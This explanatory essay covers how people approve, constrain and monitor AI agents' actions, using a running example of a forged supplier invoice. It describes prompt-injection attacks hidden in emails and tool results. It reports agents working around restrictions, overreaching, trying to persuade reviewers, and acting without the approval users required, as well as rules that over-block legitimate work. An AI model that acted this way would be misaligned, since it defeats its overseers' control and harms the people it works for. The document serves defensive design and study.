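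The bookkeeper sees that the account numbers differ and calls the supplier on the phone number she already has. She approves the payment if the supplier confirms the change. Otherwise she refuses and gives her reason, which the software passes to the agent so that it doesn't just repeat the request. The system in *Shall We Approve?* also tells a blocked agent not to attempt the same operation by another route. Instead of refusing, the bookkeeper might edit the proposal to restore the old account number. That makes it a different payment, so the software should run its checks on the new version and show her the result before sending any money.

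A person may approve a payment at 10 a.m. that the software sends at 4 p.m. By then, a colleague could have paid the same invoice by hand, or the firm could have suspended the supplier. Just before sending the money, the software therefore compares the payment with the one the person approved, confirms that the approval has not expired, and rechecks the facts behind the decision.

The software must then pay only once, even if the reviewer clicks twice. If the bank's reply never arrives, the first transfer may still have gone through, so the software should check with the bank before sending another. Finally, it shows the reviewer the bank's confirmation and records the result. AWS recommends that the record include the reviewer's identity, the times of the request and the response, the operation, the decision, and any escalation. If nobody responds in time, AWS recommends blocking the action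 in most cases, which keeps the design at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Paying automatically at the deadline would move it to level 6.

### Why a confirmation message is weaker

In a much simpler design, the agent would write in a chat window that it is ready to pay the supplier's invoice for 4,800 pounds and ask whether to go ahead. The message could be accurate, but it leaves out the new account number. The bookkeeper's "yes" also isn't attached to any particular payment, because the model writes the tool call after reading the reply, and that call could contain a different account or sum.

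Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) point out in *Approve What, Exactly?* that a person asked to approve an agent's action is approving a description of it. They set two conditions that an approval must meet to protect anything. An attacker who controls the agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must be bound to the exact action that runs. The second condition comes from European rules for remote payments, which tie a payer's authentication code to the amount and payee shown on the screen. If either changes, the code stops working.

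Software can apply the same idea to any tool call with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from data. In practice, changing any part of the data changes the fingerprint. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Governed Agent Architecture for Natural-Language Dashboard Generation over Enterprise DataBrain*, built this into an agent that makes charts from company data. Before the agent can run a real database query, the software puts the tool's name and arguments into a standard form, computes their hash, and asks a person to approve that call. It leaves out any field that looks like a confirmation, so the model cannot approve its own request by adding "confirmed" to the arguments.

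In one of their tests, the database rejected an approved query because it contained an invalid identifier. Correcting the query changed its hash, so the agent had to get a new approval. The software also discards each approval after one call, even if the call fails, and never automatically retries a query on real data. The team staged ten faults, including changed arguments and repeated calls, and the software handled all of them as intended. Because these were planned faults in a prototype, they are weak evidence of how the software would handle determined attackers. An exact approval also doesn't guarantee that the action is right. Two of the four approved queries returned column names that didn't match what the task required.

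Even with a hash, the bookkeeper could approve a payment that differs from the one described on her screen if the agent wrote the description. Kodathala and colleagues therefore put the approval on a separate server that the agent cannot reach. The server converts the tool call into a standard description of its effects and builds the approval screen from that description. The agent can add an explanation, but only in a box that marks it as untrusted. The bookkeeper's phone signs the hash with a passkey, a cryptographic key held on the device, and the server then runs the call it stored.

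The screen still needs to show enough detail to distinguish the genuine invoice from the forged one, because both could carry the same supplier's name and sum. The phone is also a weak point, because the passkey signs whatever it receives and has no display of its own to show what that is. Kodathala and colleagues accept that a person can still approve a harmful action even when the screen describes it perfectly.

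### Stale approvals and execution grants

An approval can match an action when the person gives it but be out of date by the time the software uses it. Suppose the bookkeeper approves a payment of 4,800 pounds, and the agent then finds a late fee and raises it to 4,950. Her approval covers only the earlier amount. Or the payment might stay the same, but the firm lowers its spending limit that afternoon, so her approval was based on a limit that no longer applies.

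*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes to close this gap with an "execution grant", a single-use permission for one fully specified action. Somebody first puts the original instruction into a structured form that states its purpose, its limits and how long it is valid. The agent turns this into one complete action. A program then checks the action against root rules, which take priority, and operational rules, which can add restrictions but cannot remove any.

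The rules also say what evidence the action needs. The program classes each requirement as valid, unknown, missing, expired or conflicting, and only "valid" counts. It then records its decision in a document that identifies the action, the evidence, the versions of the rules and the time limits. This document cannot release any money. If the decision was to allow the action, a separate component issues the grant. When something tries to use the grant, the software applies one more test:

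execute only if (the grant is unused) and (the action = the action in the decision) and (the time limit has not passed) and (the rules, evidence and context are unchanged and still permit it)

A grant of approval ends up used, expired or revoked, and none of these can be reversed. The system has to run the final test, mark the grant as used and take the action in a single step. Otherwise a fact could change just after the test, or two requests could both pass the test before the grant is marked as used, causing a duplicate payment.

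The proposal includes an example payment. A company allows a transfer of up to 10,000 USDC, a digital currency, to an approved recipient called Alice, and the agent proposes to send 7,500. The rules require evidence that Alice is on the approved list, that the account holds enough money, and that enough people have approved. If someone later changes the recipient to Bob, the action no longer matches and the grant fails. A small program tested the scheme. In each of 100 trials, it received 32 simultaneous requests to use the same grant, and exactly one succeeded. The program also gave the expected result in all 34 fixed test cases. It kept its grants in memory and paid no real money, so the tests show that programmers can implement the rules, but not that a bank could depend on them.

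For the invoice, the firm could require evidence that the account number is on the supplier file or that somebody has confirmed it by phone. Without either, the software would not give permission for the payment, even if the bookkeeper clicked "approve". This is a stronger safeguard than an approval button, because a moment's inattention would no longer be enough to send the money. But the software cannot verify that the evidence is true. If the bookkeeper had called the phone number printed on the forged invoice, the record of her call would still count as valid.

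The scheme only protects routes that require a grant, so an agent that could log in to the bank's website wouldn't need one. The final test is also very strict. The context in the worked example includes the account's balance and the version of its ledger, so an unrelated payment would apparently void the grant. The program could then decide again, perhaps without asking the bookkeeper again if her approval was still valid. The single-step requirement is harder to meet when the money moves at a bank, because the firm's software can mark the grant as used but doesn't control the bank's ledger.

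*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) divides the work in much the same way. One layer proposes an action, another decides, a third issues the authority, an enforcement point verifies that authority, and the target system carries out the action. The book presents a conceptual model and reports no measurements, but the division clearly benefits the firm because an agent that misreads an invoice cannot also authorize the payment.

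### Approving an action or a plan

Each approval covers one action, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that operations that seem safe individually can combine in harmful ways. The agent might first ask to update the supplier's record with the new bank details, which looks like routine clerical work. An hour later it might ask to pay the supplier, and the screen would correctly show that the account number matches the file. The bookkeeper could approve both requests for sensible reasons and still pay the fraudster. She also sees only the actions the agent proposes, so if it never suggests ringing the supplier, that option won't appear on her screen.

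Plan approval makes this sort of problem easier to see. The agent might propose to read the morning's invoices, update any supplier records that have changed, and pay everything that is due. The bookkeeper can see that the updates would come from the same emails that ask for money, and she can add a phone call between the updates and the payments. But when she approves the plan, the agent hasn't opened the invoice, so she has no account number to look at. Later steps of a task often depend on the results of earlier ones, and Pochampally and colleagues note that previewing all of them may be infeasible.

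The execution-grant proposal deals with this by requiring complete details and a separate grant for each action. An approved plan can set limits on those actions but can't authorise them. The firm could do something similar by having the bookkeeper approve the plan for the morning's invoices, then making the agent stop for her approval at every change of bank details and every transfer. This would cover most of what each method misses, but it would take more of her attention, and the whole approach depends on her noticing a bad payment when she sees one.

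### Gates in current products

Most agent products already have an approval step. Kodathala and colleagues cite a survey of 21 production systems, 15 of which relied on approval while the agent was running. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes how these steps differ. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Manus, a general-purpose agent, ask about individual commands, while ChatGPT Actions asks about calls to outside services. ChatGPT Actions and Manus's default mode offer only "allow" or "deny". Users of Claude Code can write rules about what to allow, refuse or ask about, or choose a mode that skips approval.

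AWS documents two kinds of gate for its Bedrock Agents service. With "user confirmation", the agent pauses before a particular function, and the developer's application shows the user the function's name and parameter values and asks for a yes or no. With "return of control", the application receives the function call and can change the parameters, run its own checks or reject the call. A firm that wanted its bookkeeper to correct an account number would probably need the second. With both, the developer sets any time limits. When the approver isn't the person using the agent, AWS suggests a separate workflow that pauses, issues a token, and continues when an approval application returns the token with the reviewer's decision.

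Some agents write a program that calls several tools, and a person may need to approve a call partway through. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes how its Code Mode handles this. The developer marks which tools need approval, and when the program reaches one, the system stores the tool's name and arguments and pauses. After approval, it reruns the program from the start, taking the results of completed calls from a log instead of repeating them, and then makes the approved call. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a system that scans the program for sensitive tools and waits for approval before running any of it, though developers can also set it to approve automatically.

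These products supply a way to pause, but developers have to build much of the rest of the sequence. Cloudflare's sample program for expense claims checks a claim, waits up to seven days for approval, and then processes the stored claim without checking anything again. The sample approval screen records the approver as "admin" no matter who clicks the button. The sample also sets the amount in the list of pending claims to zero, with a comment that the real figure would come from elsewhere. These are teaching examples, and Cloudflare advises developers to show users every argument and keep an audit trail. A developer who copied the code would still have to add a second check and a record of who approved each claim.

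Kodathala and colleagues found related gaps when they audited ten software frameworks that run agents. They could measure how firmly approvals were tied to actions in eight of the frameworks. In four of those eight, the action could still change after a person approved it. They judged that none of the ten produced an approval record that an outsider could verify.

AWS also describes standing approvals, in which a reviewer approves a pattern once and later actions that match it go ahead without further approval. It tells developers to limit each one to a specific command, form of parameters or resource, to make it revocable, and to exclude higher-risk operations or have people reconfirm them regularly. The bookkeeper might approve payments of up to 300 pounds a month to the electricity company's existing account. She would then decide before the bills arrived, and the software would apply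 her decision to payments she never saw.

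## The view that people should set limits in advance and software should enforce them

The bookkeeper's standing approval for the electricity bill is a small example of this approach. She decides once, and software applies her decision to every matching payment. A firm could control all of its agent's actions this way by writing a permission policy that sets out in advance which actions the agent may take, which it may not, and which need a person's approval.

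The main argument for a policy is that people can write it when they have time to think. The owner and the bookkeeper could draft it on a quiet afternoon and ask their accountant to look it over, while somebody who approves payments one at a time may have to decide at five o'clock with thirty more in the queue. The software applies the same test to the three-hundredth payment as to the first, and an urgent or flattering email has no effect on a program that only compares account numbers. If the firm finds a mistake in the policy, one correction fixes it for all later payments.

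### Stating a policy and turning it into rules

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions, and tried out five commercial agents. They divide a permission system into three parts: how the user states a policy, how the system turns it into rules that software can apply, and how the system enforces those rules while the agent works.

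The bookkeeper might state her policy by picking "always", "once" or "never" from a menu, by writing in plain English, or by filling in structured rules. The system might use her policy as stated, or translate it with ordinary code or a language model. Some systems predict a policy from each request instead of asking her for one. To enforce the policy, the software can check each action with ordinary code, have a language model judge it, or ask her.

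Twelve of the 21 proposals were designed to save users effort, eleven used formal rules, and twelve enforced their rules deterministically, so that the same action under the same conditions always gets the same answer. None fully combined all three. Combining them is difficult because plain English is quick to write but vague, and precise rules need either a skilled author or a translator that may get them wrong. Michael and Roesner still think it is achievable, because several systems combined two of the three. They found that none of the proposals included a proof that its enforcement code was correct, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

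A language model that translates policies into rules can produce rules that no person would have written. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a model turn the written policies of a simulated airline and a simulated shop into rules for their customer-service agents. The clause "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had logged in, including the two tools that log customers in. Their program therefore compares each candidate rule with the list of tools and the inputs those tools accept. Without using a language model, it repaired or rejected 37% of the airline's rules and 13% of the shop's.

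With the surviving rules in force, the share of state-changing calls that broke policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. But one early rule passed the structural checks and still refused 95.9% of the calls in runs where the agent had done its task correctly. Yu and colleagues found this only by replaying recorded runs. The firm could similarly run its draft policy over last year's payments before switching it on.

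### A policy for the invoice

The program that runs Claude Code enforces its users' allow, refuse and ask rules. Instructions in the user's prompt affect what the model tries to do, but Anthropic notes that they don't change what the program allows. A short policy for the firm might read:

1. Refuse any payment to an account that is not on the supplier file.
2. Refuse any change the agent tries to make to the supplier file.
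3. Ask the bookkeeper about any payment above 5,000 pounds.
4. Allow payments to accounts on the supplier file.

The second rule stops the agent from adding a forger's account to the file and then paying it. The third and fourth rules overlap, so the same four rules can produce different policies depending on the order in which the software checks them. Claude Code checks its refuse rules first, then its ask rules, then its allow rules, and applies the first match. Under that order, the software would ask the bookkeeper about a 6,000-pound payment to an old supplier. Docker's *Permissions* describes a product that checks allow rules before ask rules, and *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* recommends the same order. Under that order, the software would make the payment without asking.

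The policy blocks payment of the emailed invoice for 4,800 pounds because the account is new. This saves the firm's money if the invoice is forged, but it holds up a legitimate bill if the supplier has changed banks. In that case, the agent can't fix the problem because it isn't allowed to edit the supplier file.

Yu and colleagues tested a very similar rule on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the material that an agent reads. The rule let a banking agent pay only people whom the user had named or who appeared in the transaction history. Without any defence, 46.5% of the attacks succeeded, but with the rule in place, none of 288 runs sent money to the attacker. On tasks with no attack, the agent's success rate fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, although with only 16 tasks that drop could be chance. In one of those tasks, the user asked the agent to pay a bill saved in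 a file. The account number appeared only in the file, so the rule blocked the payment.

The same experiment supports writing the policy in advance. Yu and colleagues ran Progent, a system that has a language model write a new policy for each request, and 5.6% of the attacks got through. Most of these were on requests to pay a bill that didn't name an account, so the policy had nothing to compare with the attacker's account number. Progent also completed fewer ordinary tasks, at 62.5%, though the gap between the two defences could be due to chance.

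A policy like this can also allow too much. In 8 of the 288 runs, the agent made a payment the attacker had requested but sent it to somebody already in the transaction history, which the rule permits. In the invoice example, a known supplier could bill the firm twice for 4,800 pounds, and the four rules would allow both payments.

Other researchers have proposed rules that would let a genuine new payee through. A sample rule in *Environment Steering* (2026) requires the recipient's account to appear in a bill that the agent fetched. It would have allowed the bill in the file to be paid, but also the forged invoice, which contains the forger's account number. *TraceGrant* (2026) describes replaying one payment with and without hostile text in the invoice. The software paid the clean version but blocked the other, because the agent's proposed recipient and amount no longer matched the invoice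 that the system had accepted as evidence. This check protects a real invoice that somebody has tampered with, but it would not catch an invoice that was false from the start, because the proposed payment would match it.

So the firm can't use a rule about where the account number appears to distinguish a forged invoice from a genuine one. It could instead change the first rule from "refuse" to "ask". The software would then refer every new account to the bookkeeper, who can ring the supplier, and handle routine payments itself.

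### Sandboxes

Permission rules work best on tools with a few well-defined inputs, such as a payment function. But coding agents can run almost any command on a computer, and the same command can take many forms. Anthropic warns that a rule on a command covers the form Claude usually writes and isn't a security boundary around the program.

A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a running program can reach, regardless of the command. A University of Vermont guide to Claude Code explains that the agent's own software checks the permission rules, while the operating system's kernel enforces the sandbox on each command and any program the command starts. The sandbox doesn't cover Claude Code's built-in tool for reading files, so a careful user needs permission rules too. Lecture slides from UT Austin reduce the choice to two questions, what the agent can touch and when it must ask,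 and advise users to decide each one deliberately, once. In 2026, agents sometimes worked around restrictions that people had set, which is a good reason to have a boundary outside the agent's own software.

But a sandbox is too coarse to control how an agent uses the access it has. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if the sandbox permits email, an agent following a hidden instruction can still send private data in an ordinary-looking message. Likewise, a sandbox that lets the firm's agent reach the bank would let it pay anybody.

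### Labels that travel with information

Information-flow control deals with this by tracking where data came from. The software attaches a label to each piece of data and passes it on to anything the agent derives from that data. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, use one label for trust and another for secrecy. They combine as follows:

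trusted data + untrusted data → untrusted data

readers of the combined data = (readers of x) ∩ (readers of y)

If Ann, Bob and Cara may read one document, and Bob, Cara and Dan may read another, then only Bob and Cara may read a summary of both.

Two policies use these labels. The trusted-action policy allows a consequential call only if the agent decided on it using trusted data and the inputs that matter are also trusted. The permitted-flow policy allows the agent to send data out only if every recipient is allowed to read it. An account number from an emailed invoice would carry the "untrusted" label, so a payment to that account would fail the trusted-action policy no matter how the agent rewrote or summarised the email.

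This is a strong guarantee as long as the labels are correct, but it can block much more than fraud. Once the agent reads the email, everything it decides may depend on untrusted text, so even a payment to the supplier's old account would fail. Kolluri and colleagues report that defences of this sort have cut the share of AgentDojo tasks that agents complete by up to 30%. However, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which introduced the system they built on, described the loss from its own system as modest.

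Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison is unfair to these defences. An agent without labels often has to stop and ask a person before each consequential action, and the benchmark doesn't count those questions. They therefore measure the share of tasks an agent can finish with at most k human approvals:

TCR@k = (tasks completed with k approvals or fewer) ÷ (all tasks)

They also count the approvals needed on the tasks that succeed. On AgentDojo, basic labels reduced that number by a factor of up to 1.5 with no loss in completed tasks. Their own agent, PRUDENTIA, reduced it by a factor of up to 1.9. PRUDENTIA takes the policies into account when planning, for example by opening an untrusted document only if the task requires it. These counts come from runs without attacks and assume that a person would approve each request, so they measure the effort saved but not how well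 people would judge the remaining requests.

PRUDENTIA can also ask a person to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action based on it. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. Endorsement seems riskier for invoices. If the bookkeeper endorsed the forged email, its account number would become trusted, and the payment could go through without the bookkeeper approving it.

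### Separating the planner from the reader

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works and proposes an extension. One model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A second model reads untrusted documents but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.

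Suppose the bookkeeper asks for payment of the latest invoice. The planning model, which hasn't seen the invoice, writes a program that fetches the email, has the reading model extract the account number and the amount, and calls the payment tool. If the email also contains an instruction to send the firm's payroll to a stranger, the reading model can't send it, and the program has no step that would. The instruction can't reach the planning model either, because the interpreter stores the reading model's answers as values in the program.

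The email can still supply a false account number. CaMeL therefore tags every value with its sources and its permitted readers, and the interpreter checks those tags before each tool call. A rule for payments might be:

at every step: if the plan sends money, then neither the recipient nor the amount comes from untrusted data

That stops the forged invoice, but applied strictly it would also stop nearly every genuine one, because the amount normally comes from the supplier's email too. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL and their extension on 97 AgentDojo tasks with no attacks, and both systems blocked 17, including 6 of the 16 banking tasks. Another 22 of the 97 failed because the plan didn't do what the user wanted, which better planning models might fix. The drop in performance varies a lot with the model, and Yu and colleagues cite losses of 3 to 32 percentage points in CaMeL's own main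 evaluation.

CaMeL checks calls one at a time, so it has no natural way to express a rule about a whole sequence of calls. For example, the firm might want the agent to make no payment after a change of bank details until somebody has confirmed the change. Before any tool runs, CaMeLoT converts the plan into a diagram of every state it could pass through, then uses a program called a model checker to search all the possible paths for one that breaks a rule. If it finds such a path, it describes the problem to the planning model, which can repair the plan.

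Nikolaou and colleagues tested seven rules of this sort on an agent that handles security alerts, including one that required human approval before the agent cut a computer off from the network. They wrote an unsafe plan to break each rule. CaMeLoT rejected all seven plans, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They expected this result because they had chosen rules beyond CaMeL's capabilities. CaMeLoT can confirm that a plan includes a call to a confirmation tool, but not that anybody spoke to the supplier.

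### The reviewer in Claude Code

Nobody can write a precise rule for every command a coding agent might run. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore added automated reviewers, separate models that allow or block an agent's actions in place of a person. People still set the limits in advance, mostly in ordinary prose, but a model decides how they apply to each action. Enforcement is no longer deterministic, but the rules can cover cases nobody listed.

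Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change in August for individual and team plans, and Anthropic later extended it to interactive sessions on every plan. In auto mode, the user's own rules usually apply first. Claude Code can then read files and edit most files in the project folder without review, but it sends most other actions to the reviewer.

The reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's written instructions, and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or tool results. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent might otherwise talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and that hostile instructions usually arrive in tool results. Adding this material also made the reviewer worse at catching agents that had gone beyond what the user wanted.

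Withholding it limits what the reviewer can check. If the user never named a particular job on a server, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it. In the invoice example, such a reviewer would receive the bookkeeper's request to pay the morning's invoices and a payment call with an account number. It wouldn't receive the email or the contents of the supplier file, so it couldn't tell whether the account was new.

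The review has two stages. A quick first pass gives only a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same material goes through a slower pass in which the model reasons before deciding. In Anthropic's original tests on 10,000 real actions, the second pass reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it also raised the share of dangerous actions missed, from 6.6% to 17% in 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached.

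By default, the reviewer blocks actions such as sending sensitive data to outsiders, deleting cloud storage in bulk, changing live systems, and force-pushing, which can overwrite the shared history of a code project. Anthropic sorts the reviewer's rules into hard refusals, soft refusals and exceptions. A user can get past a soft refusal by describing the exact action, such as "force-push this branch", but a general request like "clean up the repo" is not enough. A hard refusal holds even if the user asks for the action, and no exception overrides it. Leaking data falls under hard refusals, so a user who wants to send such data must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own hard refusals.

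When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets a reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the task. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the pending action. Users can't change either limit. If nobody is present to answer, the blocked action doesn't happen and the agent carries on with other work.

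### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can act freely inside a sandbox, and its reviewer considers only requests to go outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. After the denials, the agent found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Overall, they report that sessions stop for a person roughly 200 times less often than under manual approval.

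| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions reviewed | Most actions that the user's rules don't settle, apart from reading and routine file edits | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary |
| The agent's messages | Withheld | Included, except its hidden reasoning |
| Results of tool calls | Withheld | Relevant ones included |
| Repeated blocks | After 3 in a row or 20 in a session, it asks the user | After 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews, it ends the agent's turn |

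OpenAI's *Auto-review* says the reviewer can also make its own read-only checks, though it rarely does. A reviewer with this much context could notice that an account number isn't on the supplier file. But it would also read the forged email, which might contain text aimed at the reviewer. AWS advises against letting a model classify actions after it has read the same untrusted material as the agent, and that advice applies here too. Trębacz and colleagues found in their own tests that people and AI systems could mislead Auto-review into approving some commands. On artificial test cases, Auto-review denied 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of attempts to run hostile code or steal data through hidden instructions.

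Anthropic paid a third party, Trajectory Labs, to test both products with 72 attack scenarios, each run ten times. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. This difference is weak evidence of which reviewer is better, because only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models with no reviewer. The results within Codex are more informative. When the agent had full access and no reviewer, 19.03% of attacks succeeded, so Auto-review and the sandbox together stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI has changed its reviewer since then.

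This approach appeals to businesses because agents can work for hours without stopping. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at its business customers ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), and that the reviewer caught far more planted dangerous commands than paid human testers did. The 25% figure doesn't come from a randomised trial, so developers who chose auto mode may already have been more productive. More proposed changes also don't necessarily mean more useful software.

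### Objections to automated enforcement

Michael and Roesner object that users often can't tell whether an automated reviewer is making decisions or how it makes them. They set the Claude chatbot to require approval before creating email drafts, but it repeatedly created them without asking. They concluded that an automated reviewer had inferred permission from their request. The only way to prevent this was to block the tool. In Claude Code, users can print the default rules, but Anthropic's servers now do some of the reviewing under built-in rules that may differ from the defaults and that users can't print. Some refusals also give only a broad category, such as "Unauthorized Access".

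Companies can reduce this problem without giving up reviewers. OpenAI publishes its reviewer's policy and lets businesses replace part of it. When Michael and Roesner tested Codex, Auto-review was off by default, but once turned on it applied to every tool in the session. In Claude Code, users can switch auto mode off, or write rules that refuse an action or ask the user about it before the reviewer runs. These measures help, but users still can't tell from a published policy how a model will apply it to a particular command.

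A harder objection is that rules can't contain everything a person meant. Anthropic's original announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the reviewer might allow a risky action if the user's intent was unclear. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For instance, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" as permission to force-push, or took approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

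Anthropic responds by requiring more exact consent. A user has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite, and the approval normally covers that action once. Users can also forbid something in conversation, but the reviewer may lose track of this when the software shortens a long transcript, so Anthropic tells users who want a firm guarantee to write a refuse rule. Such a rule applies regardless of the user's intent, which removes the guesswork but brings back the problem of the genuine invoice.

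Fixed limits also depend on people writing them carefully, and many don't. Anthropic found in June 2026 that about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules to allow shell commands. Many of these rules allowed any code in a given programming language, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything. OpenAI found similar rules among its own staff. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules while it is on, so the automated reviewer protects users from their own policies. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and a first payment to an unfamiliar bank account probably deserves the same review.

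## The view that the system should involve people only when their attention is worth the cost

If the software sends every new bank account to the bookkeeper, it treats a 15-pound refund and a 4,800-pound invoice alike, however likely each account is to be false. It could instead estimate how much her answer would help, and interrupt her only when that outweighs the disruption.

One reason for this view is that few of an agent's actions seem to need a person's attention. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified nearly a million tool calls made by customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Claude Code users approve 93% of the permission prompts they see, and Anthropic reports that people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic, which has an interest in the matter because it sells agents, argues that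 rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

### Acting, asking and doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) turned this idea into a rule that software could follow. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the software can take the next step. The paper's example was LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something, using a text classifier initially trained on about 1,000 messages. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct. If the user ignored its question, it apologised and disappeared.

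The rule gives each option two values, one for when the user wants the action and one for when they don't. If p is the probability that the user wants it, then for each option:

expected value = p × (value if wanted) + (1 − p) × (value if unwanted)

The software acts, asks the user, or does nothing, depending on which option has the highest expected value. Asking is usually better than taking an unwanted action but worse than simply doing what the user wanted, because the question takes time. So asking tends to be the best option when the probability that the user wants the action is in a middle range. Below that range the software does nothing, and above it the software acts.

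These thresholds depend on the user's situation. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying to somebody deep in another task, so LookOut should require a higher probability that the user wants help before opening one. If the user is in a hurry, a missed chance to help matters more, so the threshold for acting falls. Horvitz also found that people spent more time on longer emails before they wanted scheduling help, so LookOut waited before offering it. Users could change the values behind the rule or set the two thresholds themselves.

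### The invoice with numbers

A mistaken bank transfer may be permanent, unlike a mistaken calendar entry, which takes a second to close. Let p be the probability that the firm's bookkeeper would want a given payment if she knew all the facts, including who owns the account. Suppose a wanted payment has a value of 10, an unwanted one has a value of -40, doing nothing has a value of 0, and asking her subtracts 1. These numbers are invented, and a real firm would have to choose its own.

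Suppose first that she is a perfect approver, who allows every wanted payment and stops every unwanted one. The three options are then worth:

pay without asking: 10p − 40(1 − p) = 50p − 40

ask: 10p − 1

do nothing: 0

Asking is better than doing nothing when 10p − 1 > 0, or p > 0.10. It is better than paying when 10p − 1 > 50p − 40, or p < 0.975. The agent should therefore ask when p is between 0.10 and 0.975.

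| Payment | p | Pay | Ask | Do nothing | Best option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual bill, usual account | 0.99 | 9.5 | 8.9 | 0 | Pay |
| Known supplier, new account | 0.70 | −5 | 6 | 0 | Ask |
| Bill from a company nobody has heard of | 0.05 | −37.5 | −0.5 | 0 | Do nothing |

If the agent could not ask anyone, it should pay whenever p was above 0.80. A perfect approver therefore helps below that threshold, by approving genuine payments the agent would have judged too risky, and above it, by stopping bad payments the agent would have judged safe enough.

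### When the approver misses things

Now suppose the bookkeeper still allows every wanted payment but stops only a share c of the unwanted ones. This share is her catch rate. A wanted payment still yields 9 after the cost of asking. An unwanted one costs 1 for the question, plus 40 in the share of cases she misses:

ask: 9p − (1 − p)(1 + 40(1 − c))

If she is clicking through a queue and her catch rate is only 0.136, she misses 86.4% of the unwanted payments. The expected loss from those misses is 40 × 0.864 = 34.56 per unwanted payment, so asking is worth:

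9p − 35.56(1 − p) = 44.56p − 35.56

The expected value of asking, 44.56p − 35.56, is above zero only when p is greater than about 0.80. Asking is better than paying without asking when 44.56p − 35.56 > 50p − 40, or 4.44 > 5.44p, so p must be below about 0.82. The range in which the agent should ask has therefore shrunk to between about 0.80 and 0.82.

| Catch rate | Asking is best when p is between |
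| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.10 and 0.975 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 and 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 and 0.95 |
| 0.136 | 0.80 and 0.82 |
| 0.125 or less | Never |

The last row follows from the case p = 0.80, where paying and doing nothing are equally good. Asking her is then worth 8c − 1, which is positive only if she stops more than one in eight unwanted payments.

For the supplier with the new account, where p is 0.70, the inattentive bookkeeper's "yes" would raise the probability that the payment is wanted to only about 0.73. That is still below 0.80, so the agent should hold the payment even after she approves it, whereas a design that treats her click as permission would send it.

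The value of asking depends on the approver's attention at least as much as on the agent's doubt. A question can therefore do much more harm than taking up a minute of her time. If a stream of trivial questions lowered her catch rate from 0.9 to 0.5, the value of asking her about the new account would fall from 4.8 to zero. An agent that counted each trivial question as a loss of 1 would not account for this drop.

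The calculation leaves out the possibility that the bookkeeper might also refuse genuine payments, which can lead to a late fee or the loss of a supplier. It also uses a single catch rate, although she is probably better at spotting some frauds than others.

### Learning to defer

Estimating the person's accuracy is a job for data, and researchers on "learning to defer" put it into the training of the model itself. They give the model one extra output, which hands the case to a person. The training data contain the correct answer for each case and the answer a person gave. In training, the model pays a penalty for its own mistakes on the cases it keeps and for the person's mistakes on the cases it hands over, often with a fee for the person's time. It should learn to defer when:

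person's chance of error + fee < model's chance of error

On this view, the system should hand a case to a person when the person's greater accuracy justifies the fee, rather than whenever the model has low confidence. If a model is wrong on 30% of blurred invoices and a clerk is wrong on 40%, the model should keep those invoices despite its low confidence. If the model is wrong on 5% of handwritten invoices and the clerk on 1%, the system should send them to the clerk unless the clerk's fee outweighs the benefit of fewer errors.

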